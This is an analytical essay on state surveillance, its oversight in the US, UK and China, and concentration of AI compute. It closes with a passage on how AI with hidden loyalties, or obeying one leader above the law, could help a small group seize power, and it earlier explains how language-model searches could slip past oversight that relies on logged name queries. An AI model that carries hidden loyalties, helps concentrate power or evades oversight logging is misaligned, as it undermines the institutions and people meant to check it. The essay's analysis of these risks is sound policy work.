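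US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was babysitting four young children. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. McConvey reports in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026) that her complaint alleges police had no evidence to corroborate the facial recognition match. He criticises police in Jacksonville, Florida, for the same error in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (2026).

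Courts are beginning to respond to arrests based on face recognition. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue a detective over his 2024 arrest for cheque fraud. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the ruling that police may not arrest someone on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The complaint alleges that the detective's department already had a policy against relying on a match alone. In 2024 Detroit paid $300,000 to Robert Williams, the first American known to have been wrongfully arrested because of a face recognition match, and agreed to stricter rules.

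### The position of foreigners abroad

Under Section 702, agencies may target only foreigners outside the United States, whom the Fourth Amendment generally does not protect. The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which guarantees privacy, but has long maintained that the treaty does not govern its conduct abroad.

AI companies' limits on surveillance also focus on protecting Americans. Anthropic objected to mass "domestic" surveillance, and OpenAI's assurances about its own military contract concerned Americans. In *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, Irion (2026) argues that this leaves the rest of the world a legitimate target. She wants binding international rules and recommends that the European Union insist on the same safeguards for its citizens' data as Americans receive.

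Treating foreigners differently can be reasonable. Intelligence agencies exist largely to watch foreign states and armed groups, and the US government has less power over someone in Lagos than over someone in Chicago, whom it can tax and imprison. These reasons justify spying on a foreign general, but they only weakly support analysing the messages of a whole city. An AI company could forbid mass surveillance everywhere and still let agencies investigate particular foreigners.

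### What studies of chilling effects measured

People who think someone is watching them may avoid lawful reading, speech or protest, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Jon Penney, a legal scholar, looked for this effect in traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. In a 2016 paper he compared monthly views before and after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's disclosures. Views fell by about 20%, and the monthly trend changed from rising to falling. Articles on less sensitive subjects showed no similar drop.

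Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker examined Google searches in the United States and 40 other countries over the same period. They found that people searched less for terms that might get them into trouble with the American government. The two studies support each other, since they used different data, but neither could observe individuals or their motives. Interest in terrorism may have declined for other reasons. Both studies also measured the effect of publicity about surveillance that had already existed for years.

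They also measured the general public, so they provide little evidence about the groups in this section. Former Xinjiang residents told Human Rights Watch that they avoided saying anything of substance even to their families, but nobody can compare their conversations before and after the platform arrived. Penney and the security writer Bruce Schneier now warn that AI surveillance will chill social progress, according to Citizen Lab's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026). Their warning is a forecast, but a plausible one, since people could once assume that nobody had time to read their messages.

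### Can surveillance protect the same people?

Groups that police watch closely may also suffer most from crime. Black Americans are several times as likely as white Americans to be murdered, so they have the most to gain if cameras help police catch murderers. The Metropolitan Police credited its face-recognition vans with 962 arrests in the year they produced ten false alerts. More than a quarter of those arrests were for offences involving violence against women and girls.

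The best evidence on cameras is Eric Piza and colleagues' 2019 review of 40 years of research. It found that crime fell by about 13% in places with cameras compared with similar places without them. The effect was strongest in car parks, and there was no significant reduction in violent crime. There is less evidence on face recognition. A 2024 study of 268 American cities by Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues found that cities whose police adopted the technology had lower rates of homicide and serious violence afterwards, without wider racial gaps in arrests for violence. But an earlier study by some of the same researchers linked it to wider racial gaps in arrests overall. Neither result is conclusive, because cities do not adopt face recognition at random.

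These benefits are a good argument for searching for a murder suspect's face, but a much weaker one for reading students' posts about Gaza or recording who uses the back door.

### Why those most affected have little say

The Dutch parents eventually received compensation because they could go to court, talk to journalists and find members of parliament who would pursue their cases. Many of the other people described here cannot vote for the governments that watch them. Uyghurs have no free elections, Palestinians in the West Bank cannot vote in Israel's, and a visa applicant in India has no representative in Congress. So it is unsurprising that congressional debates over Section 702 are mainly about searches for Americans.

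Secrecy makes this worse, because people rarely challenge a database entry they don't know exists. The people being watched also have no say in AI contracts, since only the government and the company negotiate the terms. A company may speak up for people abroad, but it risks losing the government as a customer, and those people cannot dismiss the company if it gives in.

Foreigners can sometimes challenge another state's surveillance in court. A group of mostly foreign journalists challenged the German intelligence service's surveillance of communications abroad. In 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that Germany's constitution protects the privacy of foreigners in other countries against the German state, and parliament had to rewrite the law.

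## How surveillance is overseen and where the checks fail

The journalists who sued the German intelligence service knew enough to bring a case, but most people under surveillance do not. The United States therefore relies mainly on insiders with security clearances to check its agencies. ODNI calls this oversight "rigorous and multi-layered", which is a fair description for Section 702, since lawyers, auditors, judges and congressional committees all examine the programme. Even a critical article, Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, accepts that the programme is more visible to the public than collection abroad under Executive Order 12333. But several of the overseers serve under the president, and many of their rules assume that a person types in each search.

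### Compliance staff and the FBI's record

Compliance staff see more than any other overseer. Justice Department lawyers review every NSA targeting decision, and they must audit every FBI search for a US person within 180 days. They report each violation they find to the surveillance court and to Congress, even if it affected only a foreigner. An agency may then have to delete data, recall a report or retrain its staff. However, these lawyers work for the attorney general, and they usually discover a violation after somebody has already read the messages.

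Internal controls failed at the FBI. In April 2022 the surveillance court discussed about 278,000 improper searches and called the violations "persistent and widespread". FBI staff had searched for 133 people arrested during the protests over George Floyd's murder and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst who searched for the donors suspected foreign influence, but Justice Department lawyers found adequate grounds for only eight of the search terms.

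The FBI's system used to include Section 702 data in searches by default, so some employees searched it without meaning to. In 2021 the FBI made staff opt in and began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. Congress wrote the opt-in rule into law in 2024. It also required a written justification and a supervisor's or lawyer's approval for every FBI search for a US person, and banned most searches meant only to find evidence of a crime.

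There is no official yearly count of improper searches, so the table gives rough estimates based on the FBI's search totals and reported rates of improper searches. FBI auditors found that 18% of the searches they checked from the year to March 2021 broke the rules, as did 4% of those from the nine months to March 2022. In 2023 the surveillance court cited a rate just under 2%, and the estimates assume that the rate has stayed at 2% since.

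| Year to November | FBI search terms for US persons | Error rate | Improper terms implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | 18% | 154,000 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | 4% | 119,000 |
| 2022 | 119,383 | 2% | 2,400 |
| 2023 | 57,094 | 2% (assumed) | 1,100 |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 2% (assumed) | 110 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | 2% (assumed) | 150 |

The auditors sampled searches rather than distinct terms, and the audit periods do not match the years in the table. The 2021 estimate is the least reliable, because about 1.9 million of that year's terms came from a single investigation into foreign hackers. Still, the improvement is far too large for the method to explain. Between 2020 and 2025, the error rate fell ninefold on these assumptions, while the number of terms fell 115-fold. Most of the improvement therefore came from searching less, and changing a default setting probably did more than telling staff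 to be careful.

A low error rate can still include serious abuses. In 2022 an FBI employee improperly searched for information about a state judge who had complained to the bureau about a police chief. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the FBI had closed its Office of Internal Auditing, which produced the first two error rates, and moved the work to another division.

### Inspectors general

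An inspector general investigates an agency from within and can read most of its records and question its staff, but can only recommend changes. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The surveillance court had approved all four applications without noticing these problems. The same office reviewed the FBI's Section 702 searches in October 2025 and concluded that the widespread abuse of earlier years had ended.

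President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, though not the Justice Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful, but she declined to reinstate the inspectors because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again. Their successors can still publish damaging reports, but they know they might lose their jobs for it.

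### The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court

The Chief Justice of the United States chooses the surveillance court's eleven judges from the federal district courts, and the president cannot dismiss them. The judges review the rules for Section 702 each year, receive notice of every violation that officials identify, and can limit or end the government's use of the programme. They sometimes appoint outside experts to argue for privacy, since the person under surveillance cannot appear.

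The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court sometimes rejects or delays surveillance requests. In January 2025 it rejected an FBI application to use a classified surveillance technique because the bureau had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the places it wanted to monitor. In 2017 the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target, after the agency had admitted breaking the rules and the court had delayed its approval.

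But judges who hear mainly from the government depend on it to be honest and thorough, as the Page applications showed. They have also been reluctant to end a programme that officials describe as vital. The court approved Section 702 again in the same opinion that criticised the FBI's violations. It could reasonably cite reforms already under way, which did work, but the improper searches had continued for years under rules the court had approved.

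The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court does not oversee collection under Executive Order 12333. Under one such programme, SOMALGET, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. According to Just Security, the FBI has no specific rules for searching data collected under the order for information about Americans, only a general duty to have a "valid purpose" and obey the law.

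### How the privacy board lost its quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was meant to look at surveillance as a whole. Congress created it after the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 recommended such a body. No more than three of its five members may belong to the same party. Members can read classified files and question officials, but they cannot stop a surveillance programme.

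Reports by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board have sometimes mattered. In January 2014 a majority of the board concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records lacked a sound legal basis. The board could not identify any case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year. In 2023 a majority recommended that agencies need the surveillance court's approval to search data gathered through foreign surveillance for information about Americans, but Congress did not adopt the recommendation.

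On 21 January 2025 the White House emailed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, two Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, asking them to resign within two days. They refused and the White House dismissed them, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). *Watching the Watchers* (Hendrix, 2025) reported that the administration had removed all three of the board's Democrats. Only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained, and the board needs three members for a quorum (EPIC, 2025).

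The board stayed open, and Williams said it was continuing "important, independent oversight" with a limited workload, according to Privacy Daily's *Fired Democratic PCLOB Member Considering Legal Action* (2025). In September 2025 the board published a review finding that intelligence agencies had updated their policies to comply with President Biden's 2022 order on surveillance. ODNI cites this review in its account of the safeguards. The review is useful evidence of what the agencies' policies require, but much weaker evidence that analysts follow them.

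LeBlanc and Felten sued. The law does not state whether the president needs a reason to dismiss a member, so both sides argued from its history and purpose. An earlier version said that members served at the president's pleasure, and Congress removed those words when it made the board independent in 2007. MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025) reports that government lawyers found it implausible that Congress would have protected members from dismissal just by removing those words.

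Judge Reggie Walton ordered the members reinstated in May 2025. He wrote that a power to dismiss them at will would make them "beholden to the very authority" they oversee, according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. In July the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended his order, reasoning that Congress must use very clear language to limit the president's power of removal. Courts have occasionally inferred such a limit for bodies that decide cases, but this board only analyses and advises. The D.C. Circuit then put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court rules in *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

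### What *Trump v. Slaughter* means for the board

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that protecting members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from being dismissed by the president without a good reason violated the separation of powers. The case involved Rebecca Slaughter, a former member of the FTC, which enforces competition and consumer law. Congress had been able to provide this protection since *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts: "If anything more is left of Humphrey's, the Court overrules it." In a separate case the same day, the Court let Lisa Cook stay on the board of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, while her lawsuit continues.

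The democratic argument for presidential control is that voters can remove a president but not a commissioner, so a commissioner whom the president cannot dismiss exercises public power without answering to voters. This argument applies more strongly to an agency that gives orders than to one that reports to Congress and the public on what other agencies are doing. If the president can dismiss the people who write those reports, voters may find it harder to judge the president.

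News From The States quotes Roberts listing the FTC's powers to make binding rules, decide cases and sue companies. The privacy board has none of these powers, so LeBlanc and Felten's best legal argument is that *Slaughter* does not apply to a purely advisory body. But they will probably lose, because they would also have to persuade the appeals court that Congress protected them from removal, and its judges have already called that unlikely.

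The case appears to have been undecided in mid-November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the court to side with them. Four days later, *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reported that judges had considered dismissals at two little-known boards, probably including this one.

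Even a victory would not restore the quorum by itself. LeBlanc's term runs until 2028, but Walton's order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) let Felten stay until 29 January 2026 at the latest. If LeBlanc returned and Williams were still serving, the board would have two members and need a third, whom only the president can nominate. Earlier presidents also left seats empty, and the board had no members from 2008 to 2012.

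### Congress

Congress can end any surveillance programme by repealing the law behind it or refusing to pay for it. Its intelligence committees receive classified briefings, but their members cannot easily tell voters what they learn. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden knew the answer was wrong but could not reveal the secret programme that contradicted it. The public learned about the programme three months later from documents that Edward Snowden leaked.

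Section 702's expiry dates give members of Congress more leverage, because officials who want a renewal have to answer questions and offer concessions. The 2024 limits on FBI searches came from negotiations over a renewal. Reformers have not won a warrant requirement, though. An amendment to add one failed in the House that year on a 212–212 tie.

The next round of talks failed. ABC News (2026) reported that on 29 April 2026 the House voted 235–191 for a three-year renewal with heavier criminal penalties and written explanations for FBI searches. The bill contained no warrant requirement, and the Senate declined to take it up. Both chambers instead agreed to a 45-day extension, which led to the lapse in June, according to the Washington Times (2026). Members voted without a public version of the surveillance court's latest opinion. Senators Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, who lead the Senate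 intelligence committee, had asked officials to publish it within 15 days, but it had apparently not appeared by 22 June, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The lapse has shown how slowly Congress's strongest check takes effect. Collection can continue until March 2027, although the court still supervises it.

### Lawsuits

An ordinary court can order an agency to stop surveillance, but only if someone proves that the surveillance affected them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged Section 702 because they regularly spoke to foreigners who were likely targets. The Supreme Court dismissed their case 5–4 because they could not show that the government had intercepted their messages, and only the government knew whether it had.

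The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence that would endanger national security if revealed. The organisation behind Wikipedia lost its challenge to NSA internet surveillance because of this privilege. TechFreedom, a think tank that supported a brief on the issue, argues that the privilege stifles civil lawsuits. The secrets may be genuine, since confirming who is being watched would warn the targets. But judges may then never decide whether a programme is legal.

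Criminal defendants have a better chance, because prosecutors must tell them before using evidence from foreign intelligence surveillance. Such notices are rare. ODNI counted six criminal proceedings with one in 2025, up from two in 2024. One earlier defendant was Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn man arrested in 2011 for trying to support terrorists. A federal judge held in December 2024 that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching Section 702 data for his messages without a warrant, but she let the evidence stand because the agents had acted in good faith.

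Lawsuits against surveillance have worked best after a leak. Once Snowden revealed the order requiring the telephone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records, those customers could show they were affected. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the call-records programme was illegal.

### Who decides that purchased data is sensitive?

These overseers can enforce only the rules that exist, and the rules for purchased data are weak. In May 2024 ODNI issued a framework for commercially available information, asking intelligence agencies to take extra care with "sensitive" data, such as records that reveal an American's pattern of life, religion or political activity. Agencies must record why they want such data, restrict who can use it and consider whether they could manage with less. These requirements are sensible, and the agencies had no common standard before 2024.

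But each agency decides for itself, without review by a judge, whether a dataset counts as sensitive. A set of phone locations without names might seem harmless to an official who wants to buy it, although staff can easily attach names later. The framework covers only intelligence agencies, so it does not govern ICE's purchases. Because it is a policy and not a law, officials can withdraw it without asking Congress. The Trump administration has already rescinded President Biden's separate framework for national-security AI.

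### When nobody types a name

Section 702 has much firmer rules, but the extra protections for Americans depend on how an analyst searches. If the analyst enters an American's name or email address, the agency must record the search. At the FBI, the search also requires a written justification, approval and an audit.

Suppose an analyst asks a language model to read every message involving a foreign campaign group and list the people organising protests at embassies. The model returns six names, two of them American. The analyst never typed the Americans' names, so the protections may not apply, and ODNI's statistics might record no searches for Americans. According to Just Security, a model can identify someone who never used the word "protest", because it matches meanings instead of exact words. The model can also write its own follow-up searches.

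An existing rule narrows the gap. According to ODNI, a search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence whether or not it names an American. An agency could also treat a model's follow-up search for an American as if an analyst had typed it. But foreign intelligence is a broad category, and if nobody records which Americans the model singled out, auditors have little to check.

The FBI has already had a similar problem with much simpler software. One of its systems had a filter that let staff pick out a target's messages with a particular person. According to the inspector general's 2025 review, the FBI did not treat use of the filter as a separate search, and so did not keep the usual records, until Justice Department lawyers concluded that it should. It is encouraging that compliance staff eventually caught the problem, but a language model gives staff many more ways to reach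 the same messages.

AI could weaken two other protections. A model could produce plausible reasons for keeping millions of messages past the usual five-year limit, faster than any official could review those reasons. It might also work out the masked names in an intelligence report from the rest of the text, so an analyst could learn them without making a request that leaves a record.

Officials do not appear to have answered this argument publicly. Any analysis by the surveillance court remains classified, according to Just Security. The intelligence agencies have directed that AI tools should let analysts meet existing standards for citing sources and separating fact from inference, and the NSA has promised that people will check the results. Those measures address accuracy more than privacy, since a model can correctly identify an American whom nobody had grounds to look for.

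Because software can record everything it does, an agency using an AI model to search messages could log every question, every message the model opened and every American it named. These logs would give auditors more information than they get when a person reads through a file, but current rules do not clearly require them.

### Judges and a tribunal in Britain

British judges get involved earlier than American ones in some kinds of surveillance. The judicial commissioners who approve warrants for bulk datasets must normally also approve interception warrants before they take effect. These current or former senior judges check whether the surveillance is necessary and proportionate, and their office inspects the agencies afterwards. The prime minister appoints commissioners for three-year terms but generally cannot remove one early without a vote in both houses of Parliament. They are much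 better protected than members of the American privacy board, although a prime minister can decline to reappoint them.

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints afterwards. Complainants do not have to prove that an agency watched them, so a case like *Clapper v. Amnesty International* could get further in Britain. The tribunal can examine secret evidence, cancel warrants, order agencies to delete data and award compensation. In 2016 it ruled that the agencies had held bulk personal datasets unlawfully for about a decade, until the government publicly admitted the practice in 2015.

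British overseers also depend on the agencies to tell them the truth. MI5, the domestic security service, kept some intercepted data too long and without proper safeguards, and did not fully inform the commissioners until 2019, years after staff had first recognised the problem. The tribunal ruled in 2023 that MI5 had acted unlawfully, but did not cancel the warrants or order the service to delete the data. People who lose a case usually learn only that the tribunal has not ruled in their favour, so they can't tell whether an agency watched them lawfully or didn't watch them at all.

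### Party supervision in China

China also supervises its officials closely, but on behalf of the Communist Party. The party's discipline inspectors share staff and offices with the National Supervisory Commission, a state body that can investigate any public official and hold suspects for months without a lawyer. They have more power than any American inspector general to punish a police officer who sells data or ignores orders.

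Chinese citizens have some protection against companies, too. Guo Bing, a law lecturer, successfully sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou that had required visitors to scan their faces. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 also applies to government bodies, but it lets them collect people's data without telling them if telling them would interfere with official duties. If an agency breaks the law, a higher office or a regulator tells it to correct the problem, but no independent court can stop a security programme that the Communist Party wants.

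Party supervision can make surveillance harsher. In 2019 The New York Times published leaked party documents about Wang Yongzhi, an official in southern Xinjiang who had built detention camps but quietly released more than 7,000 people. The party's inspectors investigated him, and he lost his post and was prosecuted. In 2017 they opened more than 12,000 investigations into party members in Xinjiang over failings in the campaign against separatism.

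## Who controls computing and frontier models, and how that control could secure political power

Wang Yongzhi was able to release thousands of detainees because the Communist Party needed people to run its camps, and people sometimes disobey. AI might let a government replace many such officials with software. The government would need powerful models and the computers to run them, and a few companies make or own most of both.

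### The supply chain

Factories make the fastest chips by printing circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that can do this. In each machine, a laser strikes droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, producing light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, short enough to print very fine details. ASML has never shipped one of these machines to China, because the Dutch government has withheld permission under American pressure. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip.

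TSMC, a Taiwanese company, does most of the manufacturing. It had 72.5% of the market for contract chip-making, in which a factory makes chips that other companies have designed, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) puts Samsung's share at 5.9% and that of China's SMIC at 5.4%. These figures include chips for cars and phones, and TSMC's share of the most advanced chips is higher. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on TSMC for their main AI chips, so a buyer who switches designers usually still depends on it.

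Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips, though Google has become a serious rival. *Who owns the world's compute?*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Google holds about 25% of all the AI compute sold since 2022, around three quarters of it on chips Google designed itself. Those chips provide about 19% of the total, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei also design AI chips, so Nvidia's share is below 81%. Nvidia also depends on a few customers, since four or five of them provide about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI.

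Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, while Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. The estimates convert every chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, an older model, by comparing peak speeds. They omit some chips and don't account for how well each type suits a particular task, but an error large enough to change the general picture is unlikely.

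There is no agreed way to measure market share in frontier models, but the amount of compute each developer uses is a rough guide to its position. The table uses tentative figures for the end of 2025 from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| Developer | Compute used, in H100 equivalents | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
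| Anthropic | probably over 1 million | Amazon, Google |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | its own data centres |
| Google DeepMind | perhaps 2 million | Google |
| Meta's AI laboratory | probably less than OpenAI | Meta, with some rented |

About 16 million H100 equivalents were probably running worldwide at the time, so OpenAI used roughly 11% of the total. The five developers together probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, to scientific and image models, and to systems that choose posts and adverts for social media. Ownership of compute is thus much more concentrated than its use. Two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent nearly all the compute they use.

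### Measuring concentration in cloud computing

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of every company's percentage share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. Squaring market shares gives large companies more weight, so a market with one dominant company scores higher than one split equally. US regulators' 2023 merger guidelines classify markets that score above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

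*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports estimates by the market-research company Synergy Research Group for cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

| Company | Share in 2025 | Share in 2026 | 2026 share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% | 676 |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% | 361 |
| Google | 13% | 16% | 256 |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% | 16 |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% | 16 |
| SpaceX, including xAI | | 3% | 9 |
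| Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce | | 2% each | 12 |
| Twelve others | | about 1% each | 12 |
| Total | | 90% | 1,358 |

Smaller companies hold the remaining 10% of the market and would add ten points at most, so cloud computing scores well below 1,800. The top five companies' contribution fell from 1,435 points a year earlier to 1,325 in 2026, mainly because Amazon lost market share. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) shows the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google rising from 61% to 63% between 2023 and 2025. It is now back to about 61%. In contract chip-making, by comparison, TSMC's share alone contributes 5,256 points.

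The index is reassuring about server rental prices, but it is less useful for judging who could deny computing to whom. It treats Anthropic as an independent competitor of Amazon and Google, although Anthropic rents much of its computing from them. If Google bought Anthropic outright, the score would rise by only 64 points, from 1,358 to 1,422, yet a leading model developer would come under the control of a company that supplies its hardware. A worldwide index is also a poor guide to the choices open to an intelligence agency, which can put secret files only on systems that its government has approved.

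### Investment ties

Cloud companies often invest in the developers that rent from them. The developer gets money and scarce chips, and spends much of the money on the investor's cloud. The investor gets a stake in the developer, a large customer, and often the right to sell its models. After a restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia together promised to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

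In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff examined the earlier deals between these cloud companies and developers and found that some gave the investor rights to be consulted, a share of revenue and access to sensitive technical information. These rights fall well short of ownership. Google held 14% of Anthropic in early 2025 but had no votes or board seat, according to court documents obtained by The New York Times.

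The developers have since added suppliers. OpenAI now also rents computing power from Amazon and Google. Anthropic added CoreWeave in April 2026 and then agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for data centres belonging to its rival xAI, Epoch AI reports. Both developers reportedly want to own more hardware, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips, according to Epoch AI. A supplier in a dispute with either developer could now do it less damage than in 2023. But Google invests in Anthropic, rents computing power to it, supplies it with chips and competes with it, so each company has several reasons to avoid a dispute with the other.

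### What suppliers can do to their customers

Depending on its position in the supply chain, a supplier can refuse a new customer, cut off an existing one, record what a customer does, or alter the system itself.

| Supplier | Refusing and cutting off | Recording use | Altering the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of chip-making machines | Can refuse a sale, or withhold parts and repairs | Learns how the machine performs | Has almost no influence over finished models |
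| Chip factory | Can refuse orders but cannot recall chips | Knows the designs and quantities | Could tamper with a chip, with difficulty |
| Chip designer | Can refuse sales and software updates | Knows the buyer but seldom the use | Could change the software that runs the chip |
| Cloud company | Can suspend an account within minutes | Logs who uses how much computing, and may store the customer's data | Could interfere with software it hosts |
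| Model developer | Can block a user or a type of request | Can keep every question and answer | Can retrain the model or rewrite its standing instructions |

Companies nearer the customer can act faster and learn more. If ASML stopped selling chipmaking machines, existing factories would keep working for a long time, whereas a cloud company can cut off a customer at once. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court.

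Governments can use the same powers through the companies. The Dutch export ban works because ASML has no competitor. A government can also demand a company's records, as American police did with Google's location data. A developer's logs could be more revealing than a location history, because people ask AI models about their illnesses, legal problems and political plans. Suppliers can also refuse a government, as Anthropic did when it kept its limits on mass domestic surveillance.

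The power to alter a model may be the most politically important form of control, and it can rest with very few people. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. People noticed within hours because the answers were bizarre, but they would have taken much longer to notice a slight bias in the chatbot's answers towards one candidate.

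### Open-weight models and new entrants

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy, change it and remove its safeguards. The developer cannot cut off users of that copy or record what they ask. In May 2026, Epoch AI judged that open-weight models such as China's DeepSeek were not too far behind the leading models in quality. An organisation that can accept a slightly weaker model can therefore use one without permission from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

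An open-weight model still needs chips, and serving a large one to many people requires a data centre full of them. Open weights weaken the developer's control over users but leave the positions of TSMC, Nvidia and the cloud companies largely unchanged. They also do little to reduce the advantage of having the best model a few months before everyone else, which is central to the fears about coups.

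New companies have made more difference in cloud computing. SpaceX and Anthropic entered Synergy's top ten for the first time in the third quarter of 2026, when worldwide spending reached $168 billion, 55% more than a year earlier. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many newcomers will struggle to make a profit and that the market will consolidate.

The use of compute could become more concentrated as well. Epoch AI considers what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's AI compute and quadrupled it every year while the world's total tripled. Their share would grow by a third annually. After t years it would be

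20% × (4/3)ᵗ

which gives 36% after two years and 84% after five. Epoch offers this as an illustration. For the two companies to keep quadrupling their compute once they had most of it, annual spending on chips and data centres would have to more than double each year, starting from about a trillion dollars. That is hard to imagine unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster.

### Why rulers have needed so many people

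The claim that AI could help a small group seize a country is a forecast, unlike data on current market shares. It starts from the fact that rulers have always needed many people to cooperate.

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, is the usual example. By 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and 189,000 informants in a country of some 16.4 million people, according to the archive that keeps its files. About one person in 180 worked for it full time, and about one in 59 was either on its staff or an informant. The historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk puts the number of informants at about 109,000, which would make the combined ratio about one in 82. At the ratio based on the archive's figures, a country of 300 million would need about five million staff and informants.

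At the Stasi's ratio of full-time staff to population, a government watching those 300 million people would employ 1.7 million staff, who would cost about $167 billion a year at $50 an hour. A language model could do some of their work for less. Suppose each person sends 50 messages a day and the government has access to all of them. At the earlier estimate of $1,000 per million messages, a model could write a short note on every message for about $5.5 billion a year. Reasoning at length about every message, at $25,500 per million, would cost about $140 billion. A government would presumably lower that cost by saving the careful reading for people it already suspected.

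Stasi officers also recruited informants, searched homes and interrogated people, which a language model cannot do. The Stasi's immense knowledge did not save the government. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The authorities knew a good deal about the organisers and had plenty of armed men nearby, but the men did not open fire. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. To protect a dictator from a protest like that, AI would have to replace the people who use force as well as the people who read letters.

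### How AI could help a small group seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that leaders of AI companies, as well as heads of state and military officers, could use AI to seize power. They describe three dangers: AI workers loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

**Loyalty to one leader.** Today, a president who wants something illegal done needs officials to do it, and any of them may refuse, stall or call a journalist. AI workers trained to obey the president above the law would carry out the order. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar is especially concerned about military AI systems that answer to a person instead of the law. A plotter might not need many such systems, since a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army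 to stay in barracks.

Existing surveillance would make such a workforce more dangerous by supplying it with targets. Tax records, phone locations and licence-plate readings could show where judges, editors and opposition politicians live and where they are on a given night. The same records could identify officers likely to resist, so the plotters could transfer or arrest them beforehand. The more a government has already linked its databases for ordinary purposes, the less preparation this would take.

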